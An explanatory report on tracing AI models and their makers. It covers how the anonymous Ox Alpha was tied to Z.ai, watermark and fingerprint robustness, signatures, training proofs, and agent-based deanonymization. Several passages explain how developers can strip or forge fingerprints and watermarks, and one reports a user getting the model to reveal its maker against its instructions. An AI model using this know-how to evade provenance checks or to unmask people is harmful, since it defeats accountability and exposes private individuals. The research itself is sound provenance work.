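| 200,000 | 0.85 | 2,000 | 0.04% |

The last row is roughly the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face in mid-2025. If the real parent is not on the list, perhaps because its developer never published it, every hit is false.

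This is why independent evidence matters so much before the test begins. An investigator might already think there is a 50% chance that a particular model is the parent, because the token counts match or because the uploader once worked with that model. A positive result then raises the chance to about 99%.

A tester could also demand a lower false-alarm rate. To make 95% of hits correct in a search of 600 candidates, the rate would have to be about 1 in 13,000. A trial on 672 unrelated pairs cannot establish a rate that low, because even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 1 in 220.

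Running a second test on the first test's hits takes less work. If both tests had the same error rates and made their errors independently, about 92% of the models that passed both would be correct matches. The real figure would be lower because similar training data could produce false hits on both tests at once. The search version of the next-token test returns at most one parent, which avoids a long list of false hits, but it can still return the wrong parent when the real one is missing from the list of candidates. Every derived model in one of its two trial groups had a parent on that list, as did most in the other. An investigator searching for the parent of a stranger's model should expect lower precision than in those trials.

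### When someone is hiding the origin

All of these results come from models whose developers were not trying to fool the test. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the person who changed the model does not know the prompts, the controls or the testing strategy. Zhang and colleagues assume that a provider may know how their method works, but does not know which questions the tester will ask and does not try to evade the test. Casper and colleagues list tracing open-weight models among the field's open technical problems.

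A developer could easily remove some fingerprints. Token counts, error messages and hidden instructions pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator can change or falsify them. Changing the model's answers takes some training. Stemma draws its questions from a public benchmark, so a developer could train a model to answer them differently, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions to make this harder. Removing every trace of the parent model is the most expensive option and could cost almost as much as training a new model, but a developer who knows which traces a test measures does not need to remove them all.

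A failed match is weak evidence if the developer had a reason to hide. A positive match is stronger evidence, but a developer could fake one, for example by copying a rival company's error messages to make that company look responsible. Investigators should give more weight to evidence that is hard to forge, such as closely matching weights.

### Finding who runs the model

Two companies running the same open-weight model should get similar answers from it, but their server software can differ. Each company chooses which settings users may change, within what limits, and what error message appears when a request fails. These choices are evidence about the operator, while tokens and answers are mainly evidence about the model.

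Server evidence also has a weakness, because many services pass requests on to others. If a reseller sends its customers' prompts to Z.ai, the customers may see Z.ai's error messages even though their contract is with the reseller. The messages help identify whose computers produced the answer, but someone else may have set up the service and decided what to use it for.

Resale can also mislead testers about which model they are testing. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, notes that recent audits found a substantial fraction of commercial services using weights that differed from the vendor's reference version. Bruckner fingerprints a model using the range of one-token answers it gives, so customers could check what they are getting without the developer's help. When someone traces an unknown model, the "known" model they compare it with may not be what the seller claims, so it's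 safer to get the known model from its developer's official weights or service.

### How outsiders identified Ox Alpha

Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and OpenCode on 20 August 2026. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter Data Points, says that the unnamed provider offered 100 trillion free tokens a day for a week. Few small developers could afford that, but many companies remained possible sources.

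The next day, Ben Davis, the independent researcher whose early coding test had made the model look strong, published a detailed case that Z.ai was its source. According to 李, Davis sent 25 prompts to Ox Alpha and to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Ox Alpha's token count was exactly 75 higher every time, as one would expect if the two models shared a tokenizer and Ox Alpha had extra hidden instructions. The instructions that Dejan later published were 56 words long, which could plausibly come to 75 tokens.

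Davis's best evidence came from video. On four test clips, Ox Alpha used exactly as many tokens as GLM-5V-Turbo, one of Z.ai's vision models. Both used about 147 tokens per second of video at any frame rate, and more at higher resolutions. Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and even Z.ai's older GLM-4.6V behaved differently. The video test therefore pointed to a recent branch of the GLM family, which text tokens alone could not do. Davis was "99% certain" that the model was a GLM.

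Another user reached the same conclusion by comparing ten models' token counts on eleven short texts, according to *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. Ox Alpha's counts matched GLM's on all eleven, and no other company's model matched on more than four. On a test of numbers, for example, Ox Alpha and GLM both used 29 tokens, while DeepSeek's model used 98. The article adds that Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3 let users change the same unusually small set of options, which Z.ai had introduced for GLM-5.3 two days before Ox Alpha appeared.

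Good evidence was therefore public within about a day, but it didn't settle the argument. On 22 August, Constantin could still report that nobody knew whose servers the model ran on. People were also putting forward at least four other companies:

- **Xiaomi** had released Hunter Alpha anonymously in March, and some users thought a fault in Ox Alpha's tokenizer resembled one in Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5.
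- **DeepSeek** attracted suspicion because Data Points, among others, wrongly associated Hunter Alpha with DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek's token counts did not match Ox Alpha's.
- **Google** became a suspect after several of its employees posted vague hints online, as Dejan recounts.
- **Microsoft** came up when someone claimed that Ox Alpha used cl100k_base, a tokenizer from OpenAI. Speculation then moved to Microsoft's unreleased MAI 2.

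The theory that Microsoft had made the model did the most damage. The technology site Wccftech first reported that the evidence favoured GLM, then updated its article to say the model might be Microsoft's, according to *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* (2026), from the Ukrainian site Internetua. One Reddit post insisted the model could not be Chinese, while another expressed "high confidence" that it was.

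The mistaken theory used the same kind of evidence as the correct one. Z.ai built the tokenizer for its 2024 GLM-4 models partly from OpenAI's cl100k_base. If later GLM models kept those tokens, the two tokenizers could produce similar counts for plain English text, and a tester who tried only a few English prompts might see a match with OpenAI's. Numbers and text in several languages would be more likely to expose the difference, and the tester needs to compare several tokenizers before declaring a match.

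On 24 August, CTGT published a broader set of tests, which The Next Web described. CTGT also found that Ox Alpha matched GLM on all eleven pieces of text it tested, including Thai, Arabic, Korean and emoji. Ox Alpha's server accepted a temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) of up to 1.0, which matched Z.ai's documented limit but not those of Google, OpenAI or xAI. Users could not switch off Ox Alpha's reasoning, which is also true of recent GLM models. When CTGT sent a faulty request, Ox Alpha returned the same distinctive error message about "incorrect role information" as the GLM models that Z.ai hosts.

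The temperature limit is weaker evidence than the error message, because Google or OpenAI could have set a lower limit for an anonymous service. A stranger who had downloaded an older GLM model would have had its tokenizer, but would probably not have reproduced an obscure message from Z.ai's servers. The stranger would also have had to add image and video abilities that the public version of GLM-5.3 lacked. The simplest explanation was that Z.ai had made the model and was running it.

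| Clue | What testers found | What it is evidence of | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text token counts | Matches with GLM on 25 prompts in one test and 11 in another | Family | Derived models usually keep their parent's tokenizer |
| Video token counts | Match with GLM-5V-Turbo on four clips | A recent branch of the family | Only four clips and a few rival models |
| Settings and limits | Same narrow options as GLM-5.3 and a temperature limit of 1.0 | Operator | Any operator can choose the same limits |
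| Error message | Same wording as on Z.ai's own service | Operator | A reseller may pass on Z.ai's messages |
| Writing style and the model's own account | Style close to GLM's, and the model named Z.ai as its maker | Family | Models can pick up style and names from other models' text |

The evidence in the last row came mainly from Dejan, who got the model to name Z.ai despite its instructions. Dejan also compared writing styles by compressing samples from different models together. Two similar texts compress well as a pair because the second repeats patterns from the first.

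Z.ai claimed the model on 26 August and said its real name was GLM-5.3-Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change the model with very few restrictions. TechNode describes the model as the first in the GLM-5 series that Z.ai built from the start to handle text, images and video together.

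Outsiders had identified the right company but had less success with the exact model. 李's report suggested that it was Z.ai's next multimodal flagship, but it was a smaller and cheaper model. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) puts it at 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active when it answers a prompt. Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, compares this with 744 billion and 40 billion for GLM-5.2, and finds that Z.ai had also redesigned how GLM-5.3-Flash handles long texts. Token counts could not have revealed any of this, because a company can use the same tokenizer in large and small models.

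## Marks and signatures placed in a model before release

The people who identified Ox Alpha relied on traces that Z.ai had left by accident. A developer can also leave evidence on purpose. It can train the model to watermark its text or to answer certain questions in a way no other model does, sign the files, or keep records of how it trained the model. The developer has to do most of this before release, so these tools depend on its cooperation.

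A company making a stealth release has good reason to cooperate, because it plans to claim the model soon and a watermark that only it can read won't reveal its name before then. A developer with a lasting pseudonym benefits from a signature, because impostors can't copy it. A developer who wants to stay completely anonymous gains nothing from either and will probably try to remove any mark already in the base model. Marks are therefore most useful when a known company puts them in a model that an anonymous person later changes.

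### Watermarks in a model's text

A language model writes by scoring every token in its vocabulary, turning the scores into probabilities and picking a token. The best-known kind of watermark makes some tokens more likely to be picked. At each step, a secret key and the preceding text determine which part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, goes on a favoured list. The software then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every token on the list.

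With an extra score of δ = 2, the odds of a favoured token against any non-favoured token rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If all tokens had been equally likely, favoured ones would make up about 71% of the text instead of 25%. The effect on real text is smaller, because the extra score changes little when one token is already almost certain to come next. This makes predictable text, such as mathematical working, harder to mark.

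The list changes from step to step, so readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the favoured tokens. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, use the standard test, which in its simplest form is:

z = (ĝ − γ) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)/n)

Here n is the number of tokens, γ is the share expected on the list by chance, and ĝ is the share found there. Suppose γ is a quarter and 80 of 200 tokens are on the list. Then ĝ is 0.40, the denominator is √(0.25 × 0.75/200) ≈ 0.0306, and z = 0.15 ÷ 0.0306 ≈ 4.9. Text without the watermark would score that high about once in two million tries. With only 50 tokens, the same 40% would give a z of about 2.4, which happens by chance about once in 140. Repeated phrases can inflate the score, so testers remove duplicates before counting.

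The verifier needs the text, the key and the tokenizer, but not the model. A high score is strong evidence that the text came from a system using that watermark, but not of who typed the prompt.

When a company hosts a model, its software adds δ as the model generates text. People who download open weights run their own software and can skip that step. The developer therefore has to build the preference into the weights, for example through distillation, which here means training the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself.

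### Which changes a watermark survives

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether such watermarks survive changes that users commonly make. They marked Meta's Llama-2-7B in several ways, altered it, and had each altered version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of passages in which they still detected the watermark, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. GaussMark, a rival method, adds small random numbers to some of the weights and tests for their effect on the text.

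| Change to the model | Distilled favoured-list watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization (storing each weight in 4 bits) | 98% | 97% |
| Pruning (setting half the weights to zero) | 100% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merge weighted 90% to the unmarked original | 4% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
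| Fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Quantization and pruning are meant to reduce the computing power a model needs without changing its answers, so they tend to preserve the watermark too. Merging and fine-tuning are meant to change a model's behaviour, and they can erase the watermark. After the most lopsided merge with the unmarked original, detection of the distilled watermark was no better than the false-alarm rate. Users don't normally have the unmarked original, so that test was harsher than most real merges, but the fine-tuning was ordinary. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals could therefore erase the watermark without knowing it was there.

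The fine-tuning rows in the table come from training that adjusted every weight. LoRA, a very popular method that trains a small set of extra weights and takes less compute, did less damage to the distilled watermark. Detection was 76% after 500 LoRA steps on web text and 52% after 2,500.

Longer training with the watermark helps it survive fine-tuning somewhat better. In a small trial on a GPT-2 model, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues distilled the watermark over about 9 billion tokens, more than 200 times the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, they detected it in 63% of passages, compared with 47% after the usual training, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

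### Attempts at a longer-lasting watermark

Merging is a common problem for watermarks. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. At every training step, the paper's method temporarily merges the marked model with its unmarked original and trains the mixture to keep the watermark. With one common merging technique, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. But fine-tuning a marked model on German or mathematics still reduced detection in that subject from about 98% to between 15% and 25%.

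Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, watermark a model by changing only its last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into token scores. The altered layer chooses among lists of favoured tokens according to the meaning of the passage, so the choice should stay much the same if someone rewords the passage. After another AI model paraphrased the text, they still detected the watermark in 91% of passages from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The marked layer is also difficult to replace. When they wiped it and retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model still wrote far worse than before.

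One method of watermarking a model's weights detects the mark by comparing how likely a text is under the marked model with how likely it is under the unmarked original. The developer must keep the original private, because anyone who had both models could work out the watermark by subtraction. A regulator would therefore have to ask the developer to run the test, even if the developer had an interest in the result. The method also can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

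*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026), an outside test of OpenStamp, had less encouraging results. The detection threshold was set so that text from the unmarked model should pass it at most 1% of the time. Before the watermarked models were modified, the test detected the watermark in 94.8% of passages from Llama-2-7B and 85.4% from Mistral-7B. Quantization and 30% pruning changed these rates by only a few percentage points, but 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning reduced them to 28.8% and 11.6%.

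Shekhar and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens, and Bakshi and colleagues used 200. The fine-tuned models' text still usually scored higher than unmarked text, so longer samples or a lower threshold would probably restore some of the lost detection. But 500 steps is a short training run, and someone trying to remove the watermark could train for longer.

*SAME* (2026) describes a different kind of mark, a private vocabulary that the model is taught, and reports that the model still responded to it after repeated fine-tuning on different tasks. This result needs independent testing too, because OpenStamp did better in its creators' tests than in the outside one.

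### Planted questions and answers

A developer can also train a model to give unusual answers to a secret list of questions. For example, a marked model might answer "Deutsch" when asked for the official language of Germany, where most models would answer "German". If someone offers the model under another name, the developer can ask it those questions and count the matching answers.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) choose answers that are sensible but uncommon. They exclude the model's most likely first tokens, which together cover 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. This let them plant 24,576 prompt-and-answer pairs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with little loss of quality.

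If the developer has M pairs, picks each answer from k options, and claims the model when m answers match, the chance of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is at most:

exp(−2(m − M/k)²/M)

With 100 pairs and three options each, an unrelated model should match on no more than about 33 on average. If the developer requires 60 matches, the chance of a false claim is below one in a million. This assumes the developer's random choices stay secret.

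Researchers disagree about how well planted pairs survive fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 pairs, fine-tuned the model on a standard set of instructions, and found that 77% still worked. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues tested the same general method on three models under six kinds of fine-tuning, and it failed completely in 17 of the 18 combinations. The two teams used different models and training settings, which may explain part of the gap. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues also found that a short hidden instruction naming the company that ran the model could stop the pairs from working.

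Their alternative is a watermark that appears only when someone writes to the model on a chosen subject or in a chosen language, such as French. To test for it, the owner asks 1,000 ordinary questions in French, joins the answers and runs the z-test on the whole text. Answers of 200 tokens would give 200,000 tokens, enough for a favoured share of just 25.5% to produce a z above 5, so even a very faint watermark can be detected. The watermark survived all 30 changes and attacks they tried, including fine-tuning on French conversations, and they estimate that a test costs about 20 cents. However, the largest model they used had 8 billion parameters, and an operator who learned that French triggers the watermark could make the model refuse to answer in French.

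Both methods require the verifier to query the suspected model, so they can identify the model behind an anonymous website but not the source of a single document. Developers can also hide a pattern in the weights themselves. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues consider such marks robust, but detecting one requires access to the suspected model's weights, which an anonymous operator is unlikely to hand over.

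### Whom a mark identifies

In the earlier example, a hobbyist fine-tunes a Llama model that a start-up then offers on its website. If Meta had planted a mark in the model before release and it survived, Meta could show that the website was running a version of Llama. The mark wouldn't identify the hobbyist, because everyone who downloaded the model got the same one.

A developer who gives a model to a few chosen customers can plant different questions in each copy. If the model then appears on an anonymous site, the developer can tell from the questions that work which customer's copy it came from. This would help in cases like Miqu, the Mistral model that a customer's employee leaked. Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, described the leaked copy as watermarked but did not say whether each customer had a different mark. Even a unique mark would have identified only the customer, and Mistral would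 still have had to find out which employee leaked the model, or whether someone had stolen it.

Customers can also work together to defeat the marks. If three of them compare their copies, they can refuse to answer any question on which the copies disagree. To counter this, Nasery and colleagues plant each pair in a random selection of copies, so that the colluding customers share some pairs without knowing which. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluders, the researchers almost always identified at least one colluder once each copy had about 500 pairs. The number of pairs needed to guarantee this grows very quickly with the number of colluders. However, three colluders must run three copies to answer each question, which triples their costs, so the researchers expect only small groups to find collusion worthwhile.

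None of this works for an ordinary open-weight release, where everybody downloads the same file. A host could give each person a different copy, but it would have to verify who they were. Each copy would also have its own hash, so users could no longer compare hashes to confirm that they had the same model.

### Signatures on model files

To sign a model, a developer creates a pair of linked keys, one private and one public, then computes hashes of the model's files and signs the hashes with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one byte of the files has changed.

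A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved exactly those files. It doesn't prove that the model is safe or that this person trained it, since anyone can sign a file they have downloaded. A signature also can't trace a derived model, because any change to the files invalidates it and the person making the change can leave it out.

Users can connect a key to a company only if they get the public key from a source they trust, such as the company's website or a service that verifies key holders. A pseudonymous developer has nobody to vouch for it, but if the same public key verifies two releases, users know that both came from the same key holder. If a platform bans the developer's account, the developer can open one elsewhere and use the same key to prove its connection to the old releases. A developer who wants to escape a bad record can start again with a new key,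 so releases signed with different keys may still come from the same developer.

The checker also needs to ask for a signature on a new message. In 2016 the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright, who claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, published what appeared to be a signature made with one of Satoshi's keys. Others soon found that the signature came from an old Bitcoin transaction, from which anyone could have copied it. The High Court in London ruled in 2024 that Wright was not Satoshi.

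Signatures could help in a stealth release too. Z.ai could have put a public key on Ox Alpha's original listing and signed a list of the model's genuine addresses, so that users could tell them from the 80 lookalike domains. It could then have used the same key to sign the announcement that the model was its own. But Ox Alpha was still a hosted model at that point, so no signature could have proved which weights were running on the server.

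A thief who copies a private key can make signatures that nobody can distinguish from the owner's. A company can warn users through its website or the press and issue a new key. A pseudonymous developer may have no other way to prove their identity, so if the developer and the thief each sign a message accusing the other of fraud, users can't tell which to believe. The developer can prepare by announcing a second key beforehand, storing it offline and using it only to cancel the first. A developer can also sell their key, after which someone else signs with it.

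### Records and proofs of training

The developer of a model should have evidence that someone who copied the model lacks, such as the training data, computing logs and earlier versions of the weights. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues note that proving ownership in a legal dispute typically takes this kind of evidence, and they also mention electricity bills.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, a page where the developer describes the model. But developers rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had influenced theirs, for example by generating some of the training data. An anonymous developer can omit or invent these details, and readers have little way to tell.

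A proof of training lets someone check a developer's training records by repeating part of the training. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records the data and settings used next. The verifier picks random stretches between saves, repeats the training from the saved weights, and checks whether the result matches the next save. If a forger had invented 100 of 1,000 stretches, checking 20 would expose at least one fake about 88% of the time. If the forger had invented only 10, checking 20 would expose a fake about 18% of the time.

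To check a developer's training records, the verifier needs the training data, the code and suitable chips, which makes the check expensive and exposes the developer's secrets. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to accept small mismatches, and a forger can try to hide within that margin. A successful check is good evidence that whoever supplied the records had access to the original training run. A pseudonymous developer could pass it without giving a name. It could also publish a hash of its records on the day of release, so that nobody could accuse it of inventing them later.

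### Forged marks and false blame

Investigators who treat a genuine watermark as a signature can blame the wrong party. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues point out that people who control a copy of a company's open-weight model can make it produce harmful text with the watermark intact. The text comes from the company's model, but the company didn't write the prompt, remove the safeguards or run the software.

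Attackers can also forge a watermark on text that the model never wrote. Some collect enough of a model's output to learn which tokens it favours and then imitate the pattern. Someone who steals the secret key can do this more easily, and can also rewrite genuine output to avoid the favoured tokens. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fairly simple changes can remove, forge or degrade such signals.

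Someone could falsely claim ownership of another developer's model by downloading it, planting their own mark in it and presenting the mark as proof that they made it. They could also search an untouched model for odd answers and pretend to have planted them. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* describes a defence called FIT-Print, which requires the claimant to match a signature specific to the model, so that unusual answers alone are not enough. *iSeal* (2025) ties the planted answers to a secret key so that nobody can trigger them by guessing.

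A simpler precaution is for the developer to give an independent party a hash of its secret questions before release. When it later reveals the questions, others can confirm that it chose them in advance. Nasery and colleagues note that operators can block any questions that become public, so the developer can't safely reuse them. It should therefore provide a separate hash for each question, so that it can reveal a few at a time and keep the rest in reserve.

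## Finding the people behind a release

Marks and fingerprints can identify a model but rarely the person who released it. To find that person, investigators study the model's website, the account that uploaded its files, the payments, and anything the developer has written.

Attribution often works as a chain. A model's listing leads to an uploader's account, the account to an email address, the address to an older account, and the older account to a name. If each of the four links has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole chain has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of being right. Two separate chains leading to the same person are stronger evidence than one long chain, provided they don't both rely on the same mistaken record.

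### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and server records | One party probably ran several sites | People register sites under false names, and unrelated sites often share a server |
| Accounts and payments | Who opened an account or received money | The holder may have lent, sold or lost control of the account |
| Blockchain transactions | Where money went | Mixing services combine many people's money |
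| Reused code | A connection between two projects | Anyone can copy published code |
| Writing style | Two texts may have the same author | An AI model can disguise or imitate a style |
| Working hours | A likely range of time zones | People work at night, and computer clocks are easy to change |
| Mistakes | A direct link between a pseudonym and a name | Someone may have planted the clue to blame another person |

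Bitcoin's transaction record is public, but it lists addresses instead of names. Spending from several addresses in one transaction normally requires the private keys to all of them, so investigators assume that one party controls them all. That assumption fails when strangers combine their payments. Investigators usually get a name only when the money reaches an exchange that has verified its customers' identities, and the account holder they identify may not be the developer.

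Programmers also have recognisable habits. In 2015, a team led by the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan identified which of 1,600 programmers had written each program from a coding contest, with 94% accuracy. Those programmers had worked alone and weren't hiding. The code released with a model is harder to attribute, because developers copy much of it from public libraries or have an AI model write it.

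Developers' mistakes are often the most useful evidence. A developer may reuse an old username, log in once without hiding their internet address, or leave a name in a file. For example, some popular software for training models records the folder a model was loaded from, and the folder's name can include the developer's login. This record is ordinary text, so a developer could also replace the login with somebody else's name.

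### Tracing the network behind ClothOff

Bellingcat's February 2024 investigation, *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography*, combined several of these kinds of evidence to link the nudify service ClothOff to three similar services, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes.

Some web addresses for Undress redirected visitors to ClothOff, and old copies of ClothOff pages named a company that also appeared on Undress and Nudify. Bellingcat then found a server that hosted 35 domains with names like "Clothoff" and "Undress". Some of the network's other sites shared servers with thousands of unrelated websites, which is much weaker evidence of a common owner.

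Bellingcat got closer to individuals by following the payments. ClothOff's sales staff told customers to buy what looked like video-game products from certain sellers on G2A, an online marketplace. Two sellers' profiles listed companies, one in Delaware and one in New Zealand. The same entrepreneur was chief executive of the Delaware company and owned 96 of the 100 shares in the New Zealand company. He did not reply to Bellingcat's questions. This is good evidence that his companies had a connection to ClothOff's payments, but it doesn't show that he ran the service, and it is even weaker evidence of who trained the image model.

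Other clues were weaker. ClothOff's main site listed an Estonian company, and Bellingcat found the company's owner through the Estonian business register. A year after publication, he told Bellingcat that ClothOff had used the company's name without permission, that his firm had never owned the sites or taken money from their users, and that he had helped The Guardian identify the people responsible. Bellingcat added his reply to the article. Whether or not his account is true, a website can list a company without its permission. ClothOff had already given a blog an apparently AI-generated photograph of its supposed chief executive.

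### Identifying people from what they write

A developer who gives a model away on someone else's platform may leave no domain or payment to trace. But many developers post descriptions of their models, answer users' questions and argue on forums. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models can identify people from this kind of writing.

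The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67% recall) and gave a wrong name for 25 (90% precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might have needed hours.

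The agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people from a career-advice forum, with 90% precision. The career posts were often about general software topics and gave no employer or project. The team also tested the agent on 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published without names. The agent offered 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be correct, though they had no confirmed identities to check against.

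For larger tests, the team built a system that searches a fixed pool of profiles in four stages:

1. **Extract:** a language model turns each person's posts into a short profile of interests, work, location and other details.
2. **Search:** software finds the profiles in the pool that most resemble the one in question.
3. **Reason:** a stronger model compares the shortlisted profiles and picks the likeliest match.
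4. **Calibrate:** the system ranks its matches by confidence and discards those below a chosen threshold.

A higher threshold gives fewer wrong names but misses more people, so the table shows recall at two levels of precision.

| Test | People sought | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
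| Match comments on films across Reddit forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's older and newer comments | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |

In the film test, the system could use only people's opinions of films. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. In the third test, at least a year separated the older comments from the newer ones, so the system had to rely on lasting traits, such as a profession or hobby.

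The reasoning stage made the biggest difference in the LinkedIn test. At 99% precision, searching alone found 4.4% of people, and an older statistical method found 0.1%. The researchers had adapted that method from a well-known attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Specialists designed the original attack by hand, but *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that agents using GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 could reproduce it from plain-language instructions when choosing among 1,000 anonymous users.

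### How the size of the search changes the results

As the pool of candidates grew, Lermen and colleagues' system found fewer people, though the decline was gradual. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

N is the number of candidates, so each tenfold increase in N reduces recall by about nine percentage points. The formula predicts 45% recall for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but the team did not test pools that large. Its results at 99% precision are also less consistent. With 89,000 candidates, the paper reports 45.1% recall in its main results but 33.0% in its test of pool size.

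In those tests, everyone the system looked for was somewhere in the pool. A real search also includes many people who are not in the pool, which creates the same base-rate problem as searching for a model's parent. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system would still find about 9% of the people with matches at 90% precision. That would require it to wrongly name only about one in a million of the people without a match. The test included only 5,000 such people, so even if the system named none of them, the true rate of wrongly naming them could be as high as about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, almost every name it gave in such a search would be wrong.

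The people in these tests also weren't trying to hide. Many had published their real names, and the researchers acknowledge that recall would probably be lower for truly pseudonymous accounts. A developer who never mentions a job, a city or a hobby would be harder to find.

Newer models have made this kind of search widely available. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used a language model to write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had discussed their work publicly on Reddit. The five best of 15 AI set-ups each identified 47–48% of these people. One of the five used GLM-5.3-Flash, formerly Ox Alpha. In six of the set-ups, 89–97% of the answers the model marked as high-confidence were correct. All the people had public web pages about themselves, so these figures may also be too high for an ordinary pseudonymous developer.

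### Comparing writing styles

Lermen and colleagues' system depends mainly on what people say, while Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied writing style in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*. Their system measures features of news articles, such as sentence length, punctuation and range of vocabulary, then asks a language model how likely it is that two articles have the same author.

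With one suspect and 500 samples of that person's work, the system scored 0.827 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The score fell to 0.595 with three suspects and 0.363 with ten. When the system had no suspects, it found nobody without a database of journalists to search, and with the database it ranked the right author first for only 7.8% of articles and in the top three for 15.6%.

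Style is therefore more useful for checking a suspect than for finding one, and it is easy to disguise. When Zhang and Zhang had a language model remove each author's most recognisable habits from the articles, the F1 score for one suspect fell to 0.561, close to chance, and the top-three success rate in the open search fell to 1.2%. A developer could get much of this protection by having a chatbot write every public message. But rewriting usually keeps the facts, so someone who mentions a rare job and a small town could still be identified.

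### Three cases from malware

Malware cases show how long a pseudonym can last when the author has strong reasons to stay anonymous and police are seriously trying to identify them.

In 2016, the Mirai malware took over internet-connected cameras and home routers and used them to overload websites. On 30 September that year, someone using the name Anna-senpai published its source code. Within four months, the journalist Brian Krebs had named Paras Jha, an American student, as the likely author. Krebs relied on old usernames, similarities between the programming skills that Jha and Anna-senpai claimed, and interviews with people who knew Jha. Jha and two others pleaded guilty in December 2017.

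Jha admitted in the plea agreement that he had published the code to create "plausible deniability" if police found it on his computers. Having a copy proved very little once thousands of other people had one. Having a copy of a model's open weights also proves very little, because anyone can download them.

**LockBit** was a ransomware service that opened in about January 2020. Its leader, known as LockBitSupp, supplied software that locked victims' files, and other criminals used it to demand payment. He was confident enough to offer $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, British police and their partners infiltrated the group's network and took control of its services in February 2024. On 7 May 2024, more than four years after the service opened, Britain, the United States and Australia named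 him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian.

After the announcement, Krebs on Security (2024) used the contact details in the US sanctions notice to search old registration records and leaked data. A phone number and a reused password connected Khoroshev to NeroWolfe, a pseudonymous malware seller active from 2011. According to the US indictment, Khoroshev used the name Putinkrab in 2019, but Krebs found no obvious connection between Putinkrab and the older accounts, and wrote that the evidence did not prove Khoroshev was LockBitSupp. LockBitSupp said the authorities had the wrong man.

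If Khoroshev was Putinkrab, starting again with a clean identity hid this from outside investigators even after they knew whom to look for. Governments may have had better evidence from the seized servers or from payments, but they did not publish all of it.

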